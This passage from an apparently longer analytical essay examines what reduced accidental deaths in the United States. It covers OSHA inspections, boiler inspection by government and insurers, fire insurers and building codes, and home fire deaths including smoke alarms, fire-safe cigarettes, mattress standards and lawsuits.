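Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found the improvement only where unions were strong. Johnson argues that bad publicity helps workers demand better conditions, and that employers act to avoid a confrontation. Press releases may therefore achieve much less without strong unions or local newspapers.

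### Why some rules worked better than others

The most successful rules required a specific fix, such as automatic couplers or rock dust, for a common cause of death or injury. OSHA's early standards dealt mostly with machinery, and Mendeloff found that injuries from getting caught in machines were 27 percent lower in 1975 than they would otherwise have been. But such injuries were only about 10 percent of the total, and the standards did nothing to prevent the strains that made up many of the rest.

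People also knew how to prevent electrocutions at work. The death rate from electrocution fell by 54 percent in the 1980s, after changes to electrical codes and OSHA rules, new government research and publicity campaigns by power companies. The CDC uses this as an example of a targeted effort that saved lives, but so much changed at once that it is hard to tell how much any one change helped.

Inspections can also reduce injuries that OSHA's standards were not meant to prevent. In Pennsylvania firms with 20 to 250 workers, inspections with citations reduced injuries that the standards were meant to prevent by 8.2 percent over two years, and other injuries by 14.4 percent. The researchers who found this pattern think a citation prompts managers to look for hazards of all kinds.

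Frequent inspections seem to do a lot to reduce deaths. An underground coal mine gets at least four federal inspections a year. OSHA and its state partners oversee roughly 8 million workplaces, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), and visit fewer than 1 percent of them a year. An underground coal mine can therefore expect more than 400 times as many visits as an ordinary workplace. This may be the main reason deaths fell so clearly after the 1969 coal act but not after OSHA's creation, although mines also had more deaths to prevent.

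The evidence on fines is less clear. Inspections that end in a fine generally reduce injuries more than those that do not, but larger fines have not always led to larger reductions. Congress raised OSHA's maximum fines sevenfold in 1990, yet Gray and Mendeloff found that an inspection with a fine reduced injuries by 19 percent in 1979–1985 and by only about 1 percent in 1992–1998. They could not explain the decline. Even after the increase, fines may have been too small to matter to most firms.

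Inspectors also need records they can trust. From 1981 to 1988, OSHA inspectors checked a firm's injury log on arrival and left if its rate was below the manufacturing average. In response, firms that might face these checks under-reported their injuries by an estimated 5 to 14 percent.

### Enforcement in 2026

Poor records are still a problem. In November 2026, the Labor Department's inspector general reported that many employers' injury data were missing, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). The inspector general also found nearly 500 inspections that OSHA may not have had authority to conduct, and said MSHA had still not acted on some recommendations from 2017.

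OSHA did not raise its fines for inflation in 2026, so their real value has fallen (*Hawaii OSHA Keeps Penalty Levels Unchanged for 2026*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a 2027 budget that would cut funding for worker protection agencies (Poydock, *Republican budget worsens underfunding of worker protection agencies*, 2026). National COSH, which campaigns for safer workplaces, says that federal enforcement is declining and deaths are rising (*National COSH Names Annual Dirty Dozen Employers*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026).

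OSHA has cited employers for breaking its fall-protection rule more often than any other rule for 16 years in a row, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA's Top 10* (2026). Guardrails and harnesses are old and simple, but construction crews move from site to site, and many finish a roof and leave before an inspector could find them.

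## Who stopped boiler explosions and city fires?

A factory boiler stays in place for years, and an expert can see it corrode, so boilers were one of the first hazards that governments and insurers tried to control by inspection. A federal law of 1852 probably prevented more than half of the boiler explosions that would otherwise have happened on American rivers. On land, an insurance company inspected boilers for decades before most states had rules for them, though its effect is harder to measure. Fire insurers wrote codes and inspected cities. They helped end the great city fires, but did much less to make sure that people could get out of a burning building.

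### Two steamboat laws

Most steamboat explosions happened at or near a landing. On early boats, the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the engine's main shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, while the fires kept burning. As the water level dropped, the exposed metal overheated and weakened, and the boiler could burst.

In 1830, an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study the causes. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the belief that water in a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

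Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required boiler inspections twice a year but did not specify what inspectors should check. Boat owners paid the inspector $5 a visit, which was his only income from the work, so he had little reason to be strict. The law also made lawsuits easier to win by treating an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could rebut it. Few victims sued anyway, partly because many owners had too little money to pay.

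The 1852 act created a federal inspection service and paid the inspectors from public funds. Every year, they had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack instead of exploding. The act also capped working pressure, required a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it, and had inspectors license engineers and pilots. At the owners' request, Congress slightly weakened liability by dropping the 1838 rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

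Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how many miles passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers, as well as how many died in explosions. Their yearly figures give these averages:

| Western rivers | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 6 | 67 | 265 |
| 1839–1852 | 11 | 111 | 92 |
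| 1853–1860 | 6 | 72 | 28 |

The death rate fell by about two-thirds after the 1838 law and again after the 1852 law. Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the first law but a large one from the second, after allowing for the long-term trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. Their projections imply about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860 without the 1852 law, compared with the 47 that occurred.

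The finding on the 1838 law is less certain than the one on the 1852 law. Langlois and colleagues do not publish the calculation behind it, and explosions per mile more than halved between 1838 and 1839. Still, the 1838 law probably did not cause this sudden improvement, because its inspections were perfunctory, people brought few lawsuits under it, and 1838 had been an exceptionally bad year.

The main doubt about whether the 1852 act reduced explosions is that boats were getting better equipment at the same time. Just before the act passed, many had installed a separate pump that kept supplying the boilers with water while the boat was docked. Boat owners were also replacing cast iron boiler heads with wrought iron. The government had also printed 10,000 copies of a new report on the causes of explosions. However, new equipment spreads gradually, whereas explosions fell from 16 in 1852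 to 5 in 1853. The death rate was also higher in 1846–1852 than in 1839–1845, so it was not already falling before the act.

Public inspection did not make steamboats safe. In April 1865, three boilers exploded on the *Sultana*, which was carrying more than 2,200 people up the Mississippi. More than 1,500 of them died, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

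### An insurer that sold inspections

The 1852 act did not cover boilers in factories. A group of steam users in Manchester, England, began inspecting its members' boilers in 1855, and another company added insurance in 1859. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought inspection and insurance together to the United States in 1866. According to Munich Re, which now owns the company, Hartford's founders saw the insurance mainly as a reason for owners to accept inspections and as a guarantee that the inspectors would do them well.

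The company charged 1 to 1.5 percent of the sum insured each year, depending on the steam pressure. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper written for the company's fiftieth anniversary, Fitch gives the example of a factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover, which would have paid $40 to $60 a year. Inspections took about half of all premium income. Inspecting less would have saved an insurer money in the short run, but Fitch warns that its losses would probably have risen by more than it saved.

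Inspectors found 1,685,920 defects between 1906 and 1915, of which 184,240 were dangerous. In 1915 alone, they found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 3,371 cracked plates and boiler heads. Some of these boilers would surely have exploded, but we can't tell how many from a count of defects. Fitch also worked in the business and had a reason to make it look good.

Early reports of the company's success are weak evidence. In April 1869, Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed a report that only one of the company's 2,500 boilers had been damaged that month, and only slightly. By 1890, the country had about 100,000 boilers, and roughly 200 exploded each year, or 1 in 500. At that rate, 2,500 ordinary boilers would have had five explosions a year, so a month without one was normal. Owners who bought insurance were probably also more careful than other owners.

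Nationally, explosions did not become less common in the company's first two decades. The company recorded 170 in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. More than a quarter were in sawmills and other woodworking shops, where owners often maintained their boilers poorly. *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook, reports 198 explosions in 1887 and a ten-year average close to both figures. The risk per boiler may have fallen, because the number of boilers was growing quickly. Factories were also running boilers at higher pressures, typically 80 pounds per square inch in 1890, up from 30 in 1850.

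### How the company's practice became law

Hartford wrote standards for building boilers in 1888, and the manufacturers' trade association adopted them a year later (Brennan, *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*). The standards were voluntary, so a factory owner could still buy a cheap boiler that didn't meet them.

On March 10, 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the building collapsed and burned. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117. Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules, which it published in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. A similar disaster in Canton, Ohio, in 1910 led to a boiler law there.

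Each state then began to write its own rules, and manufacturers had to meet all of them. One official recalled seeing a boiler with 22 different stamps on it. In 1911, ASME formed a committee to draft a common code, whose members included an insurance engineer, boiler manufacturers, a steel producer and two professors. Some manufacturers fought it. John Parker, an engineer in the boiler business in Philadelphia, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. ASME published the 114-page code in 1915.

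The code had no legal force until states adopted it. In 1919, chief inspectors from several states formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce it uniformly, so that a boiler approved in one state could be sold in another. By about 2001, 49 of the 50 states had adopted at least part of the code, according to ASME.

The states kept using the insurers' inspectors. Under Massachusetts law, either a state inspector or an insurance company's inspector can examine a boiler (Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 13*). Insurers may not cover any boiler that doesn't meet the board's rules (Massachusetts Legislature's *Mass. Gen. Laws ch. 146 § 26*). The state therefore gets inspections without paying for them, and a careless owner cannot get coverage by finding an insurer with lower standards.

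Boiler explosions now kill very few people. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* lists 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels in North America between 1992 and 2001, or about 13 a year. Relative to population, that is roughly 1 percent of the 1880 rate. The two figures do not show when the rate fell, and technology must explain much of the decline. Steel replaced wrought iron, manufacturers learned to weld boilers and X-ray the welds, and many factories switched from steam engines to electric motors.

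Railways mostly did not insure their locomotive boilers. Fitch reports that these boilers had an exceptionally bad record until the federal government began to regulate their design and inspection, and that explosions then became noticeably less frequent, though he had only a year or two of figures. Together, the locomotive and steamboat cases suggest that competent inspection mattered more than whether the inspector worked for an insurer or the government.

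### How fire insurers responded to losses

Early fire insurers were better at surviving fires than at preventing them. A fire in New York in 1835 bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 local fire insurers. Baranoff, a historian of the industry, explains that companies responded by selling policies in many cities, so that one fire could not ruin them. This brought them into competition, and they set premiums too low to cover a once-in-a-generation disaster.

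| Fire | What happened to insurers | Share of insured losses paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1871 | 68 of about 200 went bankrupt | About 40% |
| Boston, 1872 | 32 more went bankrupt | About 70% |
| Baltimore, 1904 | A few local companies went bankrupt | 90% |
| San Francisco, 1906 | 20 suspended business, some temporarily | About 90% |

The improvement came mostly from higher prices. Seventy-five companies formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters in 1866 to set uniform rates, but competition broke their agreement within four years. A second attempt after the Chicago fire also failed. In 1877, the Board left prices to local groups of agents and concentrated on statistics and fire prevention. The local groups kept rates high, which built up the reserves that paid claims from the Baltimore and San Francisco fires. The San Francisco fire still wiped out all the profit that insurers had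 made from underwriting since 1860, according to *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025).

Some local groups also used rating schedules, which added a charge for each defect in a building, such as a missing fire door, and subtracted one for each improvement. In theory, this gives an owner the same incentive as a boiler premium that depends on an inspection, but rates in 1904 typically did not reward fire-resistant construction, as the sociologist Marc Schneiberg told the Richmond Fed. Many insurance executives did not see how prevention would benefit their companies. A critic at the time complained that insurance had "removed the individual motive for fire prevention", which is the problem of moral hazard.

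Splitting risks among insurers made this worse. Twenty or more companies might each insure a small part of one commercial building, and a company rarely took on more than $10,000 in a single city block. An insurer covering a twentieth of a building would have paid the full cost of inspecting it and received a twentieth of the benefit. Employers in Germany's accident insurance associations faced much the same problem. A boiler insurer, by contrast, usually took on the whole risk itself and kept whatever its inspectors saved.

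In 1835, Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner who could not get a lower premium for making his mill safer, helped found a factory mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. If the members had fewer fires, they got the savings back. This company and others like it inspected members' mills, refused to insure those that weren't safe enough, and later promoted automatic sprinklers, which open when heat melts a metal seal. Their members had few serious losses, partly because the mutuals accepted only safer mills. But sprinklers do put out fires, and ordinary insurers eventually gave discounts for them too.

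### From private standard to legal duty

Electricity gave insurers a new reason to cooperate. In 1893, companies nervous about insuring the Chicago World's Fair hired William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect its miles of wiring. A year later, with money from two insurers' associations, he opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. In 1895, he and two colleagues ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The National Board later became the laboratory's main supporter, and manufacturers paid to have their products inspected and labelled. By 1923, Underwriters Laboratories was issuing 50 million labels a month.

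Sprinklers also needed common rules. Installers around Boston faced several incompatible standards for pipe size and sprinkler head spacing. Insurers and sprinkler companies met to agree on one, and in 1896 they founded the National Fire Protection Association.

None of these organisations could make anyone follow its rules. The electrical code shows how a private standard could become hard to ignore:

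1. Insurers' engineers agreed on the rules. The National Board brought electrical inspectors together in 1892, and a national code followed in 1897.
2. Underwriters Laboratories tested wires and fittings, so a builder or inspector could look for a label instead of testing each product.
3. Insurers could charge more for a building with bad wiring, or refuse to cover it. A merchant who needed insurance to get a loan would then have to rewire.
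4. Cities copied the rules into their ordinances, which also bound owners who had no insurance.
5. A breach then counted in court, as negligence per se where a city had adopted the code and often as evidence of negligence where it had not.

City ordinances mattered because insurers could use premiums to influence only the owners they insured. In 1890, insurance covered a little under 60 percent of the property that burned in the United States. A fire that started in an uninsured wooden shed could burn down the insured warehouse next door.

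The National Board also pressured whole cities. After the Baltimore fire of 1904, it sent engineers to examine water mains, fire departments and buildings in 55 large cities, at a cost of $183,635. In 1905, it published a model building code, which many towns adopted in full or with changes. Crawford and Goh report that 43 of the inspected cities spent $5 million on fire defences within 18 months of the first report. St. Louis carried out 55 percent of the recommendations within a year. Local politicians took notice because insurers could raise rates across a city.

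Crawford and Goh want insurers to play a similar role against climate risks, and they give the industry generous credit. The $5 million was about 1 percent of the country's fire losses in 1906, and some cities would have bought new pumps and mains anyway.

### Why the great city fires ended

A city fire grows when each burning building sets more than one other building alight. Suppose that in a wooden city with a slow fire brigade, each burning building ignites two more. If brick walls and metal shutters halve that number, each building still ignites one other and the fire keeps burning. If better water mains and faster crews instead cut it by 40 percent, each building ignites 1.2 others and the fire keeps growing. With both improvements, the number falls to 0.6 and the fire dies out. These numbers are invented, but they show why no single cause has a fixed share of the credit.

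Historians mostly describe a combination like this. Baranoff credits construction and firefighting with ending the great fires, and insurers' price-setting with softening the economic damage before then. In *Eating Smoke*, Tebeau credits changes in firefighting, insurers' strategies and building codes together. Cities began replacing volunteers with paid crews and steam-powered pumps in the mid-1800s, several decades before the National Board's model code.

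London provides some evidence that building materials mattered. After the fire of 1666, Parliament required brick or stone for the rebuilding, and the city never had another peacetime fire on that scale. Fire insurance began in London only after 1666. American cities stayed much more vulnerable to fire than European ones into the 1900s, although American owners could buy plenty of insurance.

But brick walls alone did not prevent large fires. Chicago rebuilt with brick and other materials that do not burn after 1871, and newspapers called the new buildings fireproof. About fifty years later, a large fire spread quickly through a group of these buildings, which held barrels of varnish, alcohol and gasoline (Verzoni, 2022, in *Costly Reminder*).

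Insurers probably sped up the end of city fires by spreading knowledge and pressing slow cities to act, but it is harder to argue that they were the main cause. The National Board was 38 years old when Baltimore burned, and taxpayers funded many of the most important improvements, such as water mains and paid fire departments.

### The Triangle fire and the right to get out

Fire insurers covered buildings and goods, not the people inside. Precautions that protected both, such as sprinklers, were worth the insurers' money. An extra staircase was worth much less to insurers because it could save hundreds of lives without saving any property.

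A fireproof building of steel and masonry could survive a fire that filled it with smoke and killed everyone on the upper floors. According to a review of Wermiel's *The Fireproof Building*, architects and engineers had to start thinking about how people would get out. Fire escapes became normal on New York tenements in the 1860s, but the city's rules for other buildings remained dangerously vague. Boston had the strictest exit rules until 1900. In 1903, the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago, a new building advertised as fireproof, caught fire during a matinee, and about 600 people died.

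In 1911, a fire killed 146 workers at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory, which occupied the top three floors of a ten-storey fireproof building in New York. The factory had no sprinklers, but the building is still standing. The factory's fire insurance covered the owners' stock and machinery, so the insurers owed nothing for the deaths.

Liability did little to make up for this. The day before the fire, New York's highest court had struck down the state's compulsory workers' compensation law, so families had to sue for negligence. A jury acquitted the owners of manslaughter, and three years after the fire they settled a group of the families' claims for about $75 a death.

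The response came from legislators and engineers. New York set up a commission to investigate factories, and the state passed laws that required fire drills, unlocked doors, and sprinklers in tall factories. The laws also limited how many people could work on a floor according to its exits. The National Fire Protection Association, which had worked mainly on protecting property, formed a committee on safety to life in 1913. In 1927 it published a national code for exits, which cities and states could adopt in the same way as the electrical code.

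### Can insurers act as regulators?

Legal scholars still disagree about how often insurers reduce harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the dispute as part of an argument about insuring AI developers. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the case for insurers in 2012. An insurer, much like a regulator, has to estimate how likely harm is and which precautions are worth buying, and it loses money if it is wrong. It can price, inspect and refuse risks, fund safety research, lobby for stricter laws, and make customers pay part of each loss.

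Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often do none of this well. Critics point to insurers that cut prices to win customers, fail to work together, or accept paperwork in place of precautions. Some help their customers avoid liability by hiding information, which lowers claims without making anyone safer. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, which happens when an insurer's efforts prevent more accidents than moral hazard causes. They disagree about how often that is the case.

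The boiler insurers fit Ben-Shahar and Logue's account well. They spent half their income on inspections, understood the main causes of explosions, and covered enough of each loss to profit from preventing it. The fire insurers of the 1860s and 1870s fit the critics' account better. They competed on price, ignored rare disasters and left prevention to others.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, claims in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains from making each house fire-resistant, because this also makes the neighbours' houses safer. The logic is sound, but American fire insurers avoided covering whole neighbourhoods because a single fire could have bankrupted them. They invested heavily in prevention only through joint bodies such as the National Board. Trout does prefer mutuals and other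 shared insurers for catastrophic risks, and the example of the factory mutuals supports that preference.

The same local groups that inspected buildings also fixed insurance rates, and by 1906, 19 states had passed laws against collusion between insurers. The laws had little effect, and after the Baltimore and San Francisco fires many states chose to supervise the insurers' joint rates instead of banning them.

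Insurers also protected lives mainly when a death cost them money or when the same precaution protected property. Early boiler policies covered only the boilers, machinery and buildings, but preventing explosions also prevented deaths. Later policies also covered deaths and injuries, and Fitch reports that liability and compensation laws led owners to buy much more cover. New York passed a new compensation law in 1914, after voters amended the state constitution to allow it. From then on, when a garment worker died in a fire, the employer's insurer also faced a claim for the death.

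## What reduced deaths in house fires?

Insurers and inspectors have much less influence over a private house than over a factory. Home insurance, like the early factory fire policies, does not cover lives, and inspectors seldom return after the builders leave. Yet most people who die in fires die at home. The National Safety Council, citing the NFPA, attributes about 2,920 of the 3,920 civilian fire deaths in 2024 (74.5 percent) to home fires. Many victims breathe in smoke while asleep or too frail to get out.

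Home fire deaths per person have fallen by more than 60 percent since 1980. The decline of smoking probably prevented many deaths. Smoke alarms helped too, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. There is fairly strong evidence that the federal mattress standard reduced deaths, but only weak evidence that laws requiring self-extinguishing cigarettes did.

### Fewer fires, but more deaths per fire

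| Home fires | 1980 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported fires | 734,000 | 363,000 | about 329,000 |
| Deaths | 5,200 | 2,720 | about 2,920 |
| Deaths per million people | 22.9 | 8.3 | about 8.6 |
| Deaths per 1,000 reported fires | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.9 |

The figures for 1980 and 2018 come from the NFPA, as reported by TheBigRedGuide. Between 1980 and 2024, reported fires per person fell by about 70 percent, while deaths per fire rose by 25 percent. The whole fall in deaths per person therefore came from having fewer reported fires.

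Deaths per reported fire can rise without fires becoming more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 reported fires kill seven people. If smoke alarms then allow residents to put out 300 of the nonfatal fires without calling the fire department, only 700 fires will be reported, but there will still be seven deaths. The rate rises from 7 to 10 per 1,000.

But some fires seem to have become deadlier. The NFPA found that the death rate in fires that began in upholstered furniture, or in mattresses and bedding, was more than twice as high in 2013–2017 as in 1980–1984. The share of victims aged 65 and over also rose, from 19 percent in 1980 to 36 percent in 2018, according to *Fire Safety in the United States since 1980*, a presentation by Messerschmidt, the NFPA's research director. Over the same period, the death rate among children under five fell from 58 to 7 per million.

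Faster rescue and better burn care probably explain little of the fall in deaths since 1980. Surgeons can now save patients with burns that would once have killed them. This should have reduced deaths per fire, but they rose. Many victims are also beyond help before firefighters arrive. In bed fires started by lighters, candles and matches, 72 percent of those who died were fatally injured in the area where the fire began.

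### Which fires became rarer

Messerschmidt's figures show large falls in deaths from three kinds of fire, but none in deaths from cooking fires:

| Cause of home fire | Deaths in 1980 | Deaths in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking materials | 1,820 | 680 | −1,140 |
| Heating equipment | 1,000 | 480 | −520 |
| Playing with fire | 430 | 50 | −380 |
| Cooking | 500 | 540 | +40 |
| All causes, including others | 5,200 | 2,720 | −2,480 |

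Smoking fires account for 46 percent of the total fall. That share may include people saved by smoke alarms after a cigarette started a fire, as well as the effect of people giving up smoking. Smoking fires fell by 77 percent between 1980 and 2018, whereas the number of cigarettes Americans smoked fell by 41 percent between 1980 and 2006. Some smokers also began smoking outdoors. By 2012–2016, balconies and open porches had become the most common place for a home smoking fire to start, according to the NFPA.

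Cigarette prices are a better test because they rose at different times in different states. Markowitz (2010), in *Where There's Smoking, There's Fire*, used data from 1999 to 2007 and found that a 10 percent higher price was associated with 6.3 to 7.5 percent fewer cigarette fires. Prices had no such association with cooking fires, so a general improvement in fire safety probably doesn't explain the result. The evidence on deaths was weak in this version, but the published version, Markowitz (2014), links higher prices to fewer home fire deaths.

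States that banned smoking in private workplaces had about 11 more cigarette fires every three months, compared with an average of 92. Markowitz suggests this was because smokers without ashtrays disposed of their cigarettes less safely.

Heating deaths fell for several kinds of equipment. Fires in fireplaces and chimneys killed 190 people a year in 1980–1984 and 40 a year in 2014–2018, while deaths from space heater fires fell from 610 a year to 400. Space heaters still cause most heating deaths. Safer wiring has made less difference to the total. Wiring fires became less common but killed 240 people a year in both periods, although the population had grown by about 40 percent. Deaths from playing with fire fell by almost 90 percent, probably in part because a 1994 federal rule required child-resistant lighters.

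### Smoke alarms

In 1976, the NFPA added smoke alarms to its Life Safety Code, a model for state and local laws. Alarms were present in 17 percent of reported fires in one- and two-family homes in the 1980s and in 67 percent in 2014–2018. In those later years, 12.0 people died per 1,000 reported fires in homes with neither alarms nor sprinklers, compared with 5.9 in homes with alarms but no sprinklers.

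That comparison is a poor guide to how many lives alarms saved. If alarms caused the whole difference, their spread should have cut deaths per fire by more than a quarter, but deaths per fire rose. Households with alarms may have newer homes or fewer smokers, which would exaggerate the benefit. But when an alarm helps someone put out a fire early, the fire may never be recorded, so the comparison would miss some of the benefit.

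Giving away smoke alarms has had mixed results. Oklahoma City gave away about 10,000 in an area it chose for its high rate of fire injuries. Mallonee and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1996 that the injury rate there fell by 80 percent over four years, compared with 8 percent in the rest of the city. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the rate was so high to begin with. In a randomised trial in London, DiGuiseppi and colleagues (2002) gave out about 20,000 alarms in poor neighbourhoods and found no reduction in fires or injuries. Many households had not installed their alarms or did not maintain them.

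These results suggest that requiring builders to install mains-powered alarms should work better than handing out battery alarms. In older NFPA figures published in ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, 38 percent of home fire deaths happened in homes with no alarm and another 24 percent in homes where the alarm did not work. Even a working alarm may not save someone who cannot get out. Massachusetts had 40 residential fire deaths in 2025, and investigators could determine the state of the alarms in 30 cases. According to FireRescue1, they found working alarms in 16 of those 30.

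### Sprinklers and newer buildings

Homes with both wired-in alarms and sprinklers had only 1.1 deaths per 1,000 reported fires in 2014–2018. These homes tend to be newer and are often apartments, so sprinklers do not account for all of the low death rate. But sprinklers can control a fire without anyone responding, even while the residents are asleep.

Building codes have required more fire protection in apartments than in houses. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Modern Multifamily Buildings Provide the Most Fire Protection* (2025) traced the home in which each fire victim died in 2023 and calculated these rates:

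| Deaths per million residents, 2023 | Single-family homes | Apartments |
|---|---|---|
| Built before 2000 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| Built in 2000 or later | 4.9 | 1.2 |

If newer apartments had improved only as much as newer houses, their death rate would have been about 4.4 instead of 1.2. Pew credits sprinklers, self-closing doors, fire-resistant materials and better-maintained alarms for the difference. Most states do not require sprinklers in new houses.

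This is some of the best evidence for building codes, but it doesn't come from an experiment. People in new apartments may be younger, richer and less likely to smoke than people in old ones. Deaths also fell sharply in newer buildings with two to four homes, although the less demanding code for houses generally covers buildings with only two. Pew wants cities to allow more apartments, and it counted only 23 deaths in the newer buildings, but it found much the same pattern across states.

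### Cigarettes that go out

An unattended cigarette can smoulder in a sofa for hours before flames appear. Manufacturers can make a cigarette more likely to go out by adding bands of less porous paper, which slow the burning unless someone is puffing. Cigarette companies had the technology for decades, according to *Cigarette ignition propensity, smoking behavior, and toxicant exposure*. A study that Congress ordered in 1984 concluded that such a cigarette was feasible, but later federal bills failed. New York's law requiring such cigarettes took effect in 2004, and every state had one by 2011.

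*Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths* (Yau and Marshall, 2014) found that the home fire death rate was 19 percent lower after a state's fire-safe cigarette law took effect. The estimate adjusts for differences between states and for changes in the population's age, sex and race, but not for the national decline in home fire deaths that was already under way.

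The estimate is also implausibly large. Smoking fires caused 23 percent of home fire deaths in 2010, when most states had their laws. To reduce all home fire deaths by 19 percent, the laws would have had to prevent at least about half of the deaths from smoking fires.

A stronger study, *Are fire safe cigarettes actually fire safe?* (Bonander, Jakobsson and Nilson, 2017), found no clear benefit. It compared states from 1999 to 2014 and removed changes common to all of them in a given year. There was no statistically significant effect on total fire deaths, home fire deaths or the number of cigarette fires. Deaths in cigarette fires appeared to fall, but that result disappeared when the analysis allowed each state its own trend.

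The study cannot rule out a small benefit. Its estimates pointed to a fall of around 5 percent in total fire deaths, or well over 100 deaths a year, and its data on cigarette fires were poor because fire departments had not recorded the cause of 54 percent of fatal fires. Another reason to doubt the benefit is that the cigarettes are tested on filter paper rather than furniture. They pass if at least three-quarters of them go out before burning their full length. When several laboratories tried the cigarettes on mattresses and couches, they found little evidence that the new ones were less likely to start a fire.

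### Mattresses that burn more slowly

The first federal mattress standard took effect in 1973 and required mattresses to resist ignition by a lit cigarette. Cigarette fires in beds became less common, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Flammable Fabrics Act* notice reports that fires started by lighters, candles and matches continued to kill many people, especially children. A second standard followed in July 2007. It limits how quickly a mattress gives off heat when exposed to a burner that imitates burning bedclothes. The aim is to keep the fire from growing large enough to ignite everything in the room.

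Gilbert, Butry and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the Impact of 16 CFR Part 1633 on Bed Fire Outcomes*, compared bed fires in 2005–2006 with those in 2015–2016. They used fires in upholstered furniture, which the new standard did not cover, to estimate what would have happened without the standard. Relative to furniture fires, bed fires that began with a flame fell by 12 percent, and deaths in them fell by 82 percent.

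The standard should produce that pattern, since it was meant to slow fires more than to prevent them. The timing fits too, because households had replaced between half and nine-tenths of their old mattresses by the end of 2016. The main weakness is the comparison with furniture fires, which makes the 82 percent figure too high if furniture fires became deadlier for other reasons. But deaths per bed fire, which don't depend on that comparison, also fell by 67 percent.

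Gilbert and colleagues give several estimates of the lives saved, from about 65 to 107 a year. The lower figure is easier to believe, because bed fires that began with a flame had killed only about 95 people a year before the standard. Preventing 65 deaths a year is a clear success for one rule, but 65 is less than 3 percent of the annual deaths in home fires.

### Tris and furniture foam

Earlier flammability rules for children's sleepwear had led manufacturers to introduce a new danger. The federal standard of the early 1970s required the fabric to stop burning soon after the tester removed a flame, but let manufacturers decide how to meet it. Many treated synthetic fabrics with a flame retardant called Tris. In 1977, the chemists Arlene Blum and Bruce Ames warned in the journal Science that Tris caused genetic mutations and might cause cancer in children who absorbed it through their skin.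 In federal tests, it caused tumours in rats and mice, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned it from children's clothing that year.

The dispute over furniture lasted much longer. From 1975, California required the foam inside furniture to resist a small flame for 12 seconds. Many manufacturers met the rule by adding flame retardants, and they also added them to furniture they sold in other states. The chemicals escaped into house dust, and researchers linked some of them to hormonal and developmental harm.

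Supporters of the retardants cited federal tests from 1988 in which treated products gave people about 15 times as long to escape. Babrauskas, who led those tests, later objected that the products had contained far more retardant than ordinary furniture did. In addition, a sofa's cover burns first, so the foam faces a much larger flame than the one in California's test. In 2013, California replaced that test with a smouldering test that manufacturers could pass without retardants. Congress made the new test the national standard from 2021.

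### What part lawsuits played

Lawsuits over individual fires seem to have done little to make cigarettes or furniture safer. Courts often reasoned that everyone knows a lit cigarette can start a fire. A federal court in New Jersey rejected a claim against a cigarette maker on those grounds in *Griesenbeck v. American Tobacco* (1995), and Oklahoma's Supreme Court used similar reasoning about a sofa in *Lamke v. Futorian* (1985). Suing the careless smoker is often pointless, because he may have died in the fire or have little money.

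Sleepwear makers had more to fear from lawsuits. In 1969, a four-year-old girl in Minnesota was badly burned when her cotton pyjamas caught fire at a stove. The fabric met the federal standard of the time, but a jury awarded her $750,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages, meant to punish the defendant. Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the award in *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson* (1980). By then, stricter federal rules for children's sleepwear had been in force for years, so the verdict cannot have caused them.

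Lawsuits over smoking-related disease may have prevented more fires than lawsuits over fires did. In 1998, the large tobacco companies settled claims by most states for the cost of treating sick smokers, and then raised their prices. Markowitz's estimates imply that the higher prices prevented some cigarette fires. The industry's legal troubles may also have weakened its opposition to the self-extinguishing cigarette. The Minnesota Daily quoted one man's guess that the companies stopped fighting it because they had "so many other fights". No study appears to isolate the effect of either kind of lawsuit on fire deaths.

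## Did lawsuits make consumer products safer?

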